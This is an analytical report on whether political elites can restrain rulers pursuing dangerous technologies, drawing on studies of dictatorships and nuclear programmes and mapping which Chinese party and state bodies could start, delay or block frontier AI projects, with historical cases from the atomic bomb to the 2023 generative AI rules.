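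A V-Dem policy brief reviews work by Knutsen and colleagues (2025), who recorded which groups helped keep regimes in power from 1789 to the present. Regimes with larger support coalitions survived significantly longer, as did those with more diverse supporters, while regimes with narrow coalitions were more exposed to coups and elite defection. This seems to conflict with the 2003 finding that small coalitions keep leaders in office, but both could be true because a regime can outlive many leaders. The result on diversity also suggests a practical reason for a ruler to listen to several kinds of supporters, which a measure of coalition size alone would miss.

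### Elites who can outlast the ruler

In selectorate theory, a ruler's supporters stay loyal because they would probably lose their positions under a new ruler. Political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that many members of a dictatorship's elite have power of their own. A senior party official may owe his position to decades in the party, and a general to his command. They can expect to keep their positions if the leader falls, so they have much less to fear from removing him.

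In the earlier example, the party leader could keep his ten supporters for 1 apiece because each had only a 1% chance of a place under a successor. If the party instead protects its senior members, so that each has a 90% chance of staying, a deserter can expect 90 from a successor who shares the 1,000 among ten people. The leader then has to pay each supporter 90, and he keeps 100 instead of 990. If his challenger promised to cancel the AI project that the supporters feared, going ahead with it would cost the leader another 180 in compensation, which is more than the 100 he has left. The supporters can now stop the project, even though the coalition and the selectorate are the same size as before.

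In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) looked for this kind of restraint in foreign policy. She sorted dictatorships by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether civilians or soldiers form the core of the regime, then compared how readily each type starts military conflicts.

| | Civilian core | Military core |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can hold the leader to account | Machine | Junta |
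| The leader dominates the insiders | Boss | Strongman |

Machines were more cautious about war than regimes led by bosses or strongmen. Weeks found that they can be as peaceful as democracies, according to a reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on her later book (ISSF is a forum for security scholars). The restraint comes from inside the regime, not from voters. Weeks told On Wisconsin, a university alumni magazine, that the leader of a machine knows other top people in the regime could oust him if he started a war and it went badly. Bosses and strongmen face no such threat from other elites, and nothing else reliably restrains them.

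A ruling party helps elites restrain a ruler because its senior members can expect a future in it. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* found that party dictatorships also outlast military ones, and explained this without assuming that generals and party leaders want different things. The stability that protects members against the leader also gives them something to lose from his risky ventures.

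Juntas show that accountability alone doesn't produce caution. Their officers can remove a leader, but Weeks argues that officers are less sceptical than civilians about using force, so a leader who answers to them may have little reason to hold back. The evidence on how juntas compare with bosses and strongmen is weak. *Checks and Balances*, a course text that reanalyses her data, omits that comparison because Weeks's discussion of it was so uncertain. The theoretical point still applies to AI, since an elite with the power to stop a dangerous system may not want to if it expects to profit from it.

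War also gives insiders a chance to punish the leader if it goes badly, and his fear of that punishment restrains him beforehand. Superintelligence may not give them that chance, because an AI system that did irreversible harm might leave nobody in a position to punish anyone. Insiders would have to object beforehand, based on a forecast, which is harder than objecting after a lost battle.

### Which dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons

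A nuclear weapons programme resembles a frontier AI project more than a war does. A few people authorise it, it is expensive for years, it needs scientists, and foreign governments may try to stop it. Until recently, most researchers thought the type of government had little effect on which states sought nuclear weapons. Christopher Way helped establish this consensus in two studies, then challenged it with Weeks.

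*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) argues that the earlier studies were wrong to compare democracies with all dictatorships, because this grouped personalist rulers with party leaders who faced real opposition inside their regimes. Way and Weeks separated the two and found that personalist regimes were "substantially more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons than other types of government, democratic or not. The result held when they used different start dates for the weapons programmes and a range of statistical models.

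They study the effect of one cause, personalist rule, and don't try to find everything that leads a country to want nuclear weapons. They compare regimes by type, not by the size of the coalition. A personalist regime in their sense can still have a capable bureaucracy, as Stalin's did. Its leader may fill the important posts with relatives, promote people too obscure to threaten him, or run several secret police forces that watch one another.

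Way and Weeks (2012), in a draft of *Making it Personal*, explain why this should matter. Like other rulers, a personalist dictator may want nuclear weapons for national defence or prestige, but the weapons can also protect his hold on power by deterring a foreign invasion. A weapons programme takes money, brings sanctions and provokes opposition from domestic groups who think it isn't worth it. A leader who has to sustain the programme through years of hardship needs "the long-term assent of their supporting coalition", and a personalist ruler has fewer people whose assent he must keep.

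This is the best statistical evidence that elites can restrain a ruler who wants a dangerous technology, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Way and Weeks expect personalist rulers to want nuclear weapons more and to meet less resistance, and either difference alone would produce the pattern. If party leaders in other dictatorships had less use for a bomb, they would have pursued one less often even if nobody had opposed it. Showing that elites restrained a ruler requires cases in which he wanted to go ahead and his colleagues stopped him.

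The leader's history is another possible explanation. A study summarized in Arms Control Wonk (2015) found former rebels five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar leaders without that past. Former rebels may also be the leaders who build personalist regimes. If so, some of the apparent effect of weak institutions could be due to the kind of leader who weakens them.

A ruler who is free to start a programme may still be unable to finish it. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), whose author wrote a book on the failed Iraqi and Libyan programmes, reports that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and less likely to get them. These regimes lack supporters who could have said no, but they often also lack the institutions that get difficult technical work done. The result fits the fourth question about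 each group, whether the project needs it to go ahead. Engineers and administrators can matter a great deal even when nobody is able to veto the project.

### Too few AI projects to compare

Nobody can repeat the nuclear study for AI yet, because very few governments could afford a frontier AI project. Suppose five authoritarian states could afford one, two of them are personalist, and only those two go ahead. Even this perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten if two of the five were going to build anyway, because there are ten ways to pick two countries from five.

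The results also depend on how countries are classified. Specialists disagree about whether China under Xi Jinping still has a party elite that can restrain him or has become personalist. Weeks's evidence would predict caution about war if the elite can still restrain him, while Way and Weeks's evidence would predict a greater desire for dangerous weapons if China has become personalist. With so few cases, moving one country from one group to the other could reverse the result. The Gulf monarchies are also hard to classify, because a ruling family may restrain its head as a party would while filling the top posts with relatives as a personalist dictator does.

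Elites who opposed nuclear programmes mostly worried about sanctions and wasted money. A frontier AI project may instead earn money for those same elites, and a private company may have started it before any official took an interest. Even a perfect measure of how far elites restrained their rulers over nuclear weapons would therefore not show whether they would want to restrain them over AI.

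## Which party and government bodies approve AI decisions in China

Ministries and agencies write almost all of China's AI rules, and the party and state bodies above them give political direction and approval. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy published after the American and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, adds that real political power lies with the party, which exercises it through direct chains of command or party committees inside the ministries. A ministry's signature on a regulation is therefore good evidence of who drafted it but much weaker evidence of who could have rejected it.

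Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls parts of his account informed speculation, because outsiders can barely see the turf wars and personal rivalries involved. Some lines on his organisation charts show formal control that isn't exercised in practice, and others show control that is exercised without formal authority.

### Xi and the Standing Committee

Xi Jinping can start almost any project he likes, and a Chinese AI project probably could not survive his open opposition. He leads the party and chairs its Central Comprehensively Deepening Reforms Commission. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a guide to the institutions behind Chinese technology policy, calls this commission arguably the country's most influential policymaking body. As a party commission, it sets policy above the ministries, and Xi uses it more than any other body to make major changes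 to the economic system. He also chairs the party commissions for economic affairs and for sharing technology between civilian industry and the army.

But a company doesn't seem to need his approval to begin. DeepSeek was a little-known start-up connected to a hedge fund when it built R1. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe China's leaders as seemingly surprised by what their developers had achieved. The leaders may have known about the project and been surprised only by the result, but nothing suggests that any of them had approved it.

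The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the party, formally makes decisions collectively, so its other members could overrule Xi. Neither Sheehan nor Asia Society reports a case in which they blocked him over AI. The public learns about the leadership's discussions mostly from summaries in the state media. When the wider Politburo met to study AI in April 2025, its members listened "studiously" to an expert's lecture and joined a discussion, according to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xinhua reported no disagreement, but a state news agency was unlikely to have reported any. In Svolik's terms, the members' agreement is assent only if Xi has to worry about losing their support, and the summary cannot show whether he does.

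### The party commissions

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in March 2023, has the clearest authority to start state research. According to the Asia Society, it chooses the government's strategic science missions and major research projects, coordinates the national laboratories, and settles large questions of direction. It also took over the work of four older coordinating groups, which weakened the State Council, China's cabinet, in science policy.

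Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, sees the new commission as an almost complete return to the Cold War arrangement, in which party leaders directly ran the nuclear weapons, missile and satellite programmes. AI is very different from those programmes because private companies build most of China's leading models, and a company that buys its own chips doesn't depend on the commission's list of projects.

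Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee and the most senior vice-premier, chairs the commission. Outsiders learned this only in 2024, more than a year after the commission was created, when Xinhua mentioned his title in a report on a conference speech, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, had meanwhile replaced Xi as head of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees internet policy and censorship. That change also went unannounced for months.

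Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics whom Zheng quotes, thought Ding's appointment suggested that Xi felt more politically secure than in his first two terms. If Thomas is right, Xi could presumably take the job back if Ding refused him something important. But Xi cannot read every file, and an objection from Ding or Cai may settle a question before it reaches him. In such cases their agreement would count as assent, even though neither man could prevail in a disagreement with Xi.

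### The State Council and the planning agency

The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, issues the national development plans for AI. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China a global leader by 2030. Provinces and cities responded with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan came out only in July 2017, so it cannot explain the whole rise, but the local response shows how many officials a State Council plan can mobilize.

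The same people often hold posts in both the State Council and the party, so asking whether the State Council could refuse the party is a little artificial. Ding is a vice-premier and also heads a party commission. He Lifeng, another vice-premier, runs the office of the party's economic commission, which has Xi as chairman and Li as vice-chairman.

He Lifeng also used to run the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, which his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs. The NDRC has considerable power over funding and oversees the building of a national network of computing centres. After ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the agency, without announcing it publicly, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a working group for this, but he cannot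 confirm it and doesn't know how well the coordination works. Sheehan also lists the agency's ties to He, Ding and Li but doesn't claim to know how much influence those ties add up to.

One sign of the NDRC's rise is that it signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence because it affects budgets and careers. Around the same time, officials began checking whether new regulations would hurt the economy. With these checks, the NDRC has a reason to delay restrictions on AI as well as the means to support AI projects, so it is more likely to delay a safety rule than a data centre.

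### The regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the best-documented power to block AI decisions. It is both the office of Cai Qi's commission and the government's internet regulator. It runs a compulsory register of algorithms and AI models and a system for testing models before deployment. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the agency in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to Singer and Sheehan.

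The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) treatment of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, shows the extent of its power. After DiDi listed its shares in New York in mid-2021, the CAC declared that the company had needed a cybersecurity review. During the review, it blocked the app and stopped new users from registering. DiDi eventually gave up its American listing. According to Asia Society, the CAC also controls a fund with small stakes in ByteDance and Weibo, which the companies sold under government pressure.

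For most of the past five years, the CAC tested AI models mainly for political risks, such as answers that break China's censorship rules. Sheehan reports that over roughly the last two years the CAC has widened its focus to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. In 2025 two of its subordinate bodies published a framework of AI risks that devotes significant space to extreme risks, including loss of human control. A group that writes technical standards is now working through the risks in that framework.

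The CAC doesn't always get the rules it wants. In 2023, it softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars and companies objected. The leadership also moved some of the CAC's responsibility for data to a new office under the NDRC that year, hoping data would contribute more to economic growth.

### The science and industry ministries

The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the 2017 plan and certainly led its implementation. It now serves as the office of Ding's commission, advising the leadership on the direction of science and paying for major national projects. It also administers a foundation that gives out more than $5 billion a year in research grants. Ministry officials compare it to the White House science office. It can start a university project and end one by withdrawing the grant, but it has only an indirect role in regulating companies.

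The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the use of AI in factories and other businesses. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its institutes set standards and run tests. That could let it delay a product, although Sheehan describes most of its contribution to regulation as technical support. It also took the lead on the final 2025 regulation requiring ethics reviews for sensitive research, even though the science ministry had first pushed for the reviews.

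CnAISDA, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is less likely to have a veto. Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, though it isn't formally part of the government. Some of its members have a lot of influence over AI testing and policy, but he is unsure whether the association has any power beyond theirs.

Xi can probably replace the head of every body below the Standing Committee. The leadership can also move AI policy from one agency to another. Singer and Sheehan name the science ministry as the key agency for AI until early 2020, the CAC until late 2022, and then the CAC and the NDRC together. They attribute these changes to the leaders' shifting confidence in the economy and in Chinese technology, and they don't report that any agency lost work for refusing an order. Still, officials who have watched these changes know that their own agency could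 lose the work too.

The table gives judgements on the other three questions for a frontier AI project run by a private company.

| Body | Can it start a project? | Can it stop or delay one? | Does the project need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | Yes | Yes | Apparently not to begin |
| Standing Committee | Yes, with Xi | Unclear without Xi | Only if the matter reaches it |
| Science commission (Ding) | Yes, as state research | State research, by dropping it | No, if the company has its own money and chips |
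| Cyberspace commission (Cai) | Not its role | Yes, through the CAC | For deployment |
| State Council | Yes, through national plans | Probably, by instructing ministries | Not to begin |
| NDRC | Yes, with funds and computing centres | It can withhold both | If the company relies on state support |
| CAC | Not its role | It can block deployment | For deployment |
| Science ministry | Yes, with research grants | Only what it funds | No |
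| Industry ministry | Yes, for industrial uses | It may delay products through standards | Partly, for industrial products |

### The power to halt a training run

Sheehan, Asia Society, and Singer and Sheehan describe powers over registration, testing, content, data, funding and competition, but none of these accounts names a body with explicit power to halt a training run. Such a power could still exist in the detail of a regulation or in an unpublished party instruction. According to the published accounts, the regulator's main checkpoint comes just before deployment, after training is over. A company that trained a dangerous system and used it only in-house might never reach it.

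Officials don't necessarily need an explicit power to intervene in a company's AI work. In 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. These measures seem to have been meant to keep DeepSeek's knowledge in China, but officials who can impose them can probably also tell a company to stop a training run. The DiDi case suggests that regulators can also announce a requirement after a company has acted.

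No Chinese agency visibly has the job of deciding, before a training run starts, whether it is too dangerous. Officials can intervene if they notice a problem and care enough to act, but the company doesn't have to wait for their approval. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval before the larger runs it allows, so if China joined, its government would have to give some agency that job.

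### What the top leaders have endorsed

Since 2025 the leadership has repeatedly told officials to develop AI quickly and keep it under control. At the Politburo's study session on April 25, 2025, its second on AI after one in 2018, Xi called for work on advanced chips and basic software, more computing centres, and an innovation system led by companies. He wanted China to win superiority in AI and the effort to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also warned of unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies.

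Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about how significant the warning was. Scott Singer expected new rules soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, noted that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a document and that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented. But Xi had named no particular danger, and they doubted that his words would speed up the standards agencies, which already had detailed work plans.

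In August 2025, the State Council issued its AI+ plan for spreading AI through the economy and society. The Carnegie Endowment says the plan sets targets in six areas, from scientific research to public administration. One target is to use AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy within five years. The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the work. A month before the plan was issued, Singer and Sheehan had called AI+ a "policy meme", a slogan that encouraged officials to find money for AI but didn't assign duties to ministries.

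Xi gave his most direct public warning about losing control of AI on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma 2026) reports that he had never before attended the event in person. In the official English version of the speech, *Full text* (Xi 2026), he says that AI must remain "always under human control" and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, *主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi 2026), he says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly officials must improve those measures.

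Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control that was specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she added that "control" in Chinese policy can mean the party's political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. She found it unclear whether the leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system could pursue goals its developers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a real change in posture, since safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches. She couldn't tell whether action would follow, and noted that for now China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products.

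In the same speech, Xi praised AI+, encouraged developers to publish their models openly, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He did not suggest slowing down. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more capability tests before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Both measures would strengthen the existing checkpoint without adding one before or during training.

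### General intelligence or wide use

Specialists also dispute whether Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The answer affects how easily China's leaders could accept a ban on superintelligence. If they mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, they could forbid superintelligence and still get most of what they want, but they would give up far more if AGI is their main goal.

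Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued after the 2025 session that the leaders think China can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI. She noted that after ChatGPT appeared, the government concentrated on reforming markets and widening access to data and computing power rather than putting its key resources behind a few AGI companies. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the official summary didn't mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the methods behind the recent advances.

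Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. In his view, the party pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide use together, since wide use brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs make China independent of foreign technology. The 2017 plan already listed general AI as a research topic. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city promised computing power, training data and test platforms for AGI research. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai opened its own programme in April 2025, the month of the Politburo session. Johnson takes Xi's call to win the advantage in AI, made so soon after DeepSeek's success, as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

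His evidence on local governments is strong, because their officials have supported programmes with AGI in the name. His evidence on the central leadership depends much more on interpretation. He cites a meeting at which the industry ministry called for "general large models", but the ministry contrasted these with industry-specific models, so "general" probably meant general-purpose. He also treats the AI+ plan's support for AI agents and foundation models as support for applied AGI, although an official could want both just to modernise a factory. The clearest statement he quotes came from Alibaba's chief executive, who in September 2025 called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, but this is evidence of what a large company wants rather than a decision by the party.

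Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, took a position between the two in DigiChina's 2025 discussion. She thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and came with basic safety mechanisms. Her reading fits the documents best. Data centres, chips and general-purpose models serve both aims, so officials can approve them for ordinary economic reasons without deciding whether to build AGI. They might also keep approving them because China's leaders, in the view of Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and American export controls as an attempt to isolate China.

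### Who speaks for China in the talks with Washington

Sheehan finds that, throughout the Chinese system, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack real authority over AI, while those who have it often lack the experience or the wish to meet them. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America led a Chinese delegation that included the NDRC, the CAC, both technology ministries and the party's foreign affairs commission. The Americans came from the White House's National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. Singer and Sheehan report that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, but that the Chinese delegation had other priorities and the talks stalled.

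China has since sent a more senior official, He Lifeng, who led its side at talks in New York on September 20, 2026. After the May 2026 summit, Sheehan had judged him the most logical counterpart for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who appeared to be leading for the United States, and had suggested the NDRC as a possible head of the delegation. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes consultations on economic and trade issues and mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

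He Lifeng's role is evidence that he has access to people who matter, but poor evidence that he decides on AI himself. He is a Politburo member and has a close link, through his protégé, to the agency that coordinates AI policy, so a warning given to him would probably reach those people. But he was already Bessent's usual counterpart in economic talks, and the Chinese might have sent him whatever his influence over AI. They would probably have chosen someone else if the White House had put a scientist or a general in charge.

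The talks planned for November had an agenda closer to the CAC's work. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sheehan considers the CAC the best counterpart on that subject, but as far as he knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

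Bessent also said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An American warning might therefore reach a diplomat, a trade negotiator or a regulator, and only the regulator has documented power to block a model's deployment.

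## Cases in which scientists, companies and ministries changed a technology decision

Scientists and company founders in China have few formal powers, so decisions that changed after they proposed or objected to something are better evidence of their influence than an organisation chart. There are several such cases, from the atomic bomb to the 2023 rules on generative AI. In most of them, the scientists and companies who succeeded wanted the state to build more or restrict less.

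The theory of fragmented authoritarianism describes how officials below the top leaders shape such decisions. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam, and found that ministries and provinces shared authority and often had equal rank, so they could not give each other orders. A ministry that wanted a dam had to bargain with the others, which could delay it for years or demand changes. If the theory applies to AI, many officials can delay a decision but none can stop it, and the delay should end once the top leaders agree on what they want.

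### The 1961 dispute over the bomb

Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, a day after Premier Zhou Enlai had questioned the physicist Qian Sanqiang and others about uranium, reactors and how a bomb works. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) reports that Qian had urged the state to develop atomic energy as early as 1953. The Soviet Union supplied equipment and nearly a thousand specialists until the two governments fell out. In July 1960, Mao told party leaders that China would have to rely on itself (*Mao Zedong’s Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference (Excerpt)*, 1960). The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia).

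By the summer of 1961, China could barely afford its nuclear weapons programme, because Mao's campaign to industrialise at top speed, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in famine. According to Jiao and Sun, defence industry officials wanted to suspend work on nuclear weapons and develop conventional ones, while defence research officials argued that stopping halfway is the worst thing one can do to a research programme. The two sides debated the question that summer at a meeting in the seaside resort of Beidaihe. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear effort, argued for going on, and Zhou supported him after hearing a report. Li Xuge, an aide to one of the generals involved, later recalled that those in favour of suspension had a reasonable case, since the leaders in charge of the economy only wanted to wait until it had recovered a little.

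On August 20, Nie sent Mao a report in favour of continuing. Mao, Zhou and Foreign Minister Chen Yi backed it, and China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964.

The dates suggest that the question was less open than the debate makes it sound. The ministry responsible for the bomb told the leadership in May 1961 that it hoped to test one in 1964. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), dated July 16, gave that ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers, several factories, first claim on some universities' graduates, and a trade-union sanatorium. Nie wrote his report five weeks later. The officials who wanted a pause were therefore asking Mao to reverse himself, and they failed. Jiao and Sun don't mention that anyone suffered for asking, but they published their account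 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and plainly admire the outcome, so they may have played down how bitter or close the dispute was.

The Nuclear Museum credits Mao with deciding that China's nuclear weapons project must continue even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. Time's *Red China* attributes a similar remark to Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists that China would go on "at the risk of losing our pants". Jiao and Sun also attribute the line to Chen, as a reply to a Hong Kong writer who wanted the money spent on the economy. The phrase is probably Chen's, but Mao's approval of Nie's report is good evidence that Mao made the decision to continue.

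Ministries had more success in changing the order of projects. Wenhui Bao (2015) reports that the leadership slowed the nuclear submarine programme to protect the atomic bomb project. The nuclear ministry and the navy wrote a plan to keep the core staff and continue at a low level, and Zhou approved it in principle in March 1963. A ministry could also begin new work. While most weapons designers were working on the atomic bomb, the nuclear ministry's leaders and Qian set up a separate group to study the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

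The top leaders made even fairly small decisions themselves when they cared about them. In September 1964, a commission under Zhou split over whether to test the bomb that October or the following spring. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from a history by M. Taylor Fravel, reports that Zhou took both options to Mao and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state. Mao chose the earlier date because the bomb would frighten people. Only eight people were to know the test date.

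### Sakharov's objection to Soviet tests

On July 10, 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that he would resume nuclear tests after a pause of almost three years. Andrei Sakharov, a chief designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to stop him. In a note he passed to Khrushchev during the meeting, he warned that new tests would help the United States and endanger the talks on a test ban. Sakharov recalls in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Khrushchev told him at dinner, in front of the other guests, to leave politics to the politicians. The tests resumed on September 1. At the end of October, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, which Sakharov had helped to design.

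There are two explanations for why Nie succeeded and Sakharov failed. Nie was recommending what Mao already wanted, whereas Sakharov was opposing a decision Khrushchev had just announced. Nie was also a marshal with a large organisation behind him, while Sakharov had only his reputation and the programme's need for him. These protected him for a while. He kept his job after the note and lost his access to secret work only in 1968, when an essay of his appeared abroad.

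Sakharov had more success when Soviet leaders were looking for a way to end the deadlock in test ban talks. In 1962, he suggested to his minister that Moscow accept a ban that left out underground tests, the issue blocking agreement. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty the next year. The Americans had proposed the idea earlier, and it's hard to know how much his suggestion mattered.

### The letter that led to the 863 programme

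On March 3, 1986, the scientists Wang Ganchang, Wang Daheng, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun wrote to China's leaders to propose a national effort in strategic high technology. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* connects the letter with the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which worried Chinese space scientists. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision.

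In *Formation and functioning of internal reference in six cases*, Yang and Jia (2023) translate an account of what followed, written by Wang Shaoguang, a professor at Tsinghua University. More than 200 experts spent six months drawing up a plan, which went through three rounds of scientific and technical review before the leadership approved it. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits the four scientists with the proposal and Deng personally with the approval.

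The scientists had great influence over what Deng considered but much less over how much the state spent, and they had no way to make him spend more. According to Cheung, the budgets of 863 and similar programmes in this period were tiny because Deng's priority was the civilian economy.

Chinese scientists have been able to reach top leaders through a system of confidential reports and letters that bypasses the ministries. Mao announced in 1958 that China wanted satellites, but little happened until the end of 1964, when the physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Zhou Enlai to explain their military uses. Jiao and Sun credit that letter with getting the project properly under way. In 1984, 32 scientists asked for an Antarctic research station and a ten-year budget of 110 million yuan. The leaders gave them the station a year later, but with less money than they had requested.

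Yang and Jia's source chose well-known successes, so we can't tell from these cases how many letters the leaders ignored. The scientists in all three cases also asked the state to start something or speed it up, and leaders who want a stronger country have obvious reasons to like such requests. A letter asking them to give up a weapon or a powerful AI system would be a much harder test of scientists' influence, and Sakharov's note is the closest example here.

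### The vote on the Three Gorges Dam

Opponents of the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze delayed it for decades. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Yangtze River Dam OKd by China's Parliament* (1992) lists their concerns as environmental damage, technical feasibility and cost. An encyclopedia article, *Three Gorges Dam*, reports that the authorities imprisoned some engineers who criticised the project in 1958. By the 1980s the critics had an institutional base in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. When the party planned to begin construction in 1986, the conference convened experts who recommended waiting. Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory fits this period well.

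It fits less well from August 1991, when the party leadership announced plans to start building the Three Gorges Dam within the decade. State media promoted the dam all winter and gave its critics no space. The State Council, under Premier Li Peng, unanimously approved it in principle on January 17, 1992, according to Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam*. The leaders asked the legislature, the National People's Congress, only after that.

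Of the 2,633 delegates, 1,767 voted for the dam on April 3. The other third voted against it (177), abstained (664) or did not vote (25). *Damming the Three Gorges* (Ryder and Barber, 2009), a history from a group that campaigns against the dam, calls this opposition unprecedented, and the Los Angeles Times also reported that no important proposal had ever done so badly. But the dam would still have passed by two to one if everyone who abstained or did not vote had voted against it.

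Nearly four delegates abstained for each one who voted against. Abstaining may have been a safer way to disagree, or delegates may have felt unable to judge the dam, as the title of Probe International's *‘No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness’* (2002) suggests. The full congress never debated the dam. Huang Shunxing, a delegate representing Taiwan, shouted an objection because the organisers had refused to let him speak, but the vote went ahead. The Los Angeles Times explained that officials tolerated Huang because he had defected from Taiwan, and that an ordinary delegate who protested that way could expect sharp punishment.

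The 1992 vote on the Three Gorges dam changed little. The resolution, as given in Probe International's *The Resolution on the Construction of the Three Gorges Project* (1994), put the dam into the ten-year national plan and left the State Council to proceed as conditions allowed. The experts who recommended waiting in the 1980s had more influence than 866 delegates did in 1992, because the leaders had not yet committed to the dam when the experts advised them.

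### The generative AI rules of 2023

Objections from companies and scholars changed China's rules on generative AI. The draft that the CAC published in April 2023 would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft came out, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

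The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, reflected many of these suggestions. It requires developers to take effective steps to improve the truth and accuracy of their data, but no longer to guarantee them. It also exempts anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, including companies that use their models only in-house.

Anyone can confirm the changes by comparing the two texts, but the reasons for them are less certain. Singer and Sheehan describe Baidu's lobbying as private, and the leadership had its own motives. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government also postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The CAC might have softened the rules even without the scholars' articles, but their specific amendments would then have been less likely to appear in the final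 text. The scholars probably influenced the details of a softening that the leadership already wanted.

In this case the companies persuaded the state to loosen its restraints on them. This doesn't show whether they could also persuade it to tighten them. The push for a safety institute comes closer to testing that.

### A safety institute becomes an association

The United States was due to host the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and China did not want to be left out. According to Sheehan, foreign specialists told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for an invitation. Some of China's leading AI scientists and policy experts who worried about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

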